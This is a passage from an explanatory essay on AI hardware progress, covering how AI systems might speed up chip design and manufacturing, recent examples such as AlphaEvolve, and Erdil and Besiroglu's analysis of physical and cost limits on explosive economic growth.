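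If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, AI machines would reach 181 billion in about 2029 with 4-bit numbers, 2031 with 8-bit and 2032 with 16-bit. The forecast looks good for 4-bit numbers and slightly early for 8-bit and 16-bit. The forecast for conventional supercomputers also looks reasonable, but it looks too optimistic if it includes the extra gain from better designs.

### If AI systems do chip research

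All these calculations assume that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, a chipmaker might have the equivalent of ten times as many engineers for the price of the computing needed to run them. Better chips would then make the AI engineers cheaper, so hardware could improve faster each year.

The size of the speed-up depends on how much progress extra researchers produce. *GATE*'s defaults start from an exponent of 0.4 for research labour, so ten times as many researchers would make progress 2.5 times as fast. The exponent for money is only 0.14, so ten times the budget would speed up progress by 38%. If AI makes research labour cheap, the labour exponent may be the better guide. However, neither exponent comes from chipmaking. The 0.4 is based on the development of Stockfish, a chess program whose developers can test an idea without waiting for a factory.

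In the earlier example, chip engineers spend 30% of a 24-month design waiting for simulations. If AI did the human part of the work ten times as fast, the design would take about nine months, and simulation would become the main delay. A company could shorten the simulations by buying more computers, but a wafer would still spend three months in the fab, and a new fab would still take two years to build.

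AI should speed up chip design sooner than manufacturing. A better design can use an existing process, but a new process needs repeated experiments on real wafers, and then machines from suppliers with long waiting lists. AI could still help manufacturing by choosing better experiments or finding out why a process yields too few working chips. Intel's three-year delay at 10 nanometres might have been shorter with a faster way of finding defects.

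The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about design. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and tests the results. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised, and Google put the simpler circuit into an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

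In October 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had greatly reduced the area of parts of the chip it was designing with Broadcom. He thought human designers would have found these improvements too, but said they might have needed another month. Investors expect more, and in January 2026 they put $300 million into Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up founded by two former Google researchers to automate chip design.

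Markov, who by then had joined the design-software company Synopsys, argued that Google's earlier AI for arranging the blocks of a chip was no better than existing software. Google rejects the criticism and has used the system for several generations of its TPU chips.

So far, AI research hasn't visibly changed the hardware trend. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown at the same rate as it did from Nvidia's P100 (2016) to its GB300 (2025). This is weak evidence against a later acceleration, because chips on sale in 2026 were designed mostly in 2023 and 2024, when AI systems were much less capable.

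### Physical limits and explosive growth

If AI systems could replace human workers in most jobs, the economy might grow far faster than it ever has. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to this idea, including that physical limits would prevent it. The paper defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year.

They accept that physics will stop growth eventually but think it "very unlikely" to do so this century. They estimate that fundamental limits would allow 10⁴⁰ operations a year on Earth. If replacing one worker takes about 10²³ operations a year, an estimate based on the human brain, that is enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, more than ten million times the present population.

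The conclusion would also hold under a lower limit. The corrected heat cap of about 10³⁷ operations would still be enough for 10¹⁴ workers, over 10,000 times the world's population. With as much energy as people use today for all purposes, chips as efficient as the H100 could run about seven billion workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish these fundamental limits from "limitations of our engineering capabilities", which they think could matter much sooner. For example, physics allows a hundred times as many power stations, but people would still have to build them. They treat shortages of energy, land and capital as a separate objection and rate it "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, though they dismiss it less firmly than the objection from physical law. China's economy has grown by 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. For explosive growth, the capital stock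 would have to grow about twice as fast as China's economy did in those best years, though AI could help to build it.

One of their own calculations shows how much sooner cost could matter than physics. In a simple model without any technical progress, explosive growth requires that

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put the cost at about $15,000, which requires a savings rate of 20%, an ordinary figure for a rich country.

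The $15,000 cost of an AI worker is based on an H100 performing about 4,000 trillion operations a second, a speed it reaches only with 8-bit numbers and a method that skips zeros. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the chip is about a quarter as fast, so an AI worker costs $60,000 and the required savings rate rises to 53%, higher than almost any country has managed. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, which some estimates allow, no savings rate is high enough at that price.

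At the recent rate of improvement, hardware closes a fourfold gap in three and a half years and a 40-fold gap in about nine. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the calculation holds chip prices fixed regardless of demand. If AI workers were that profitable, buyers would order far more chips than existing fabs could make, and prices would rise until new fabs opened.
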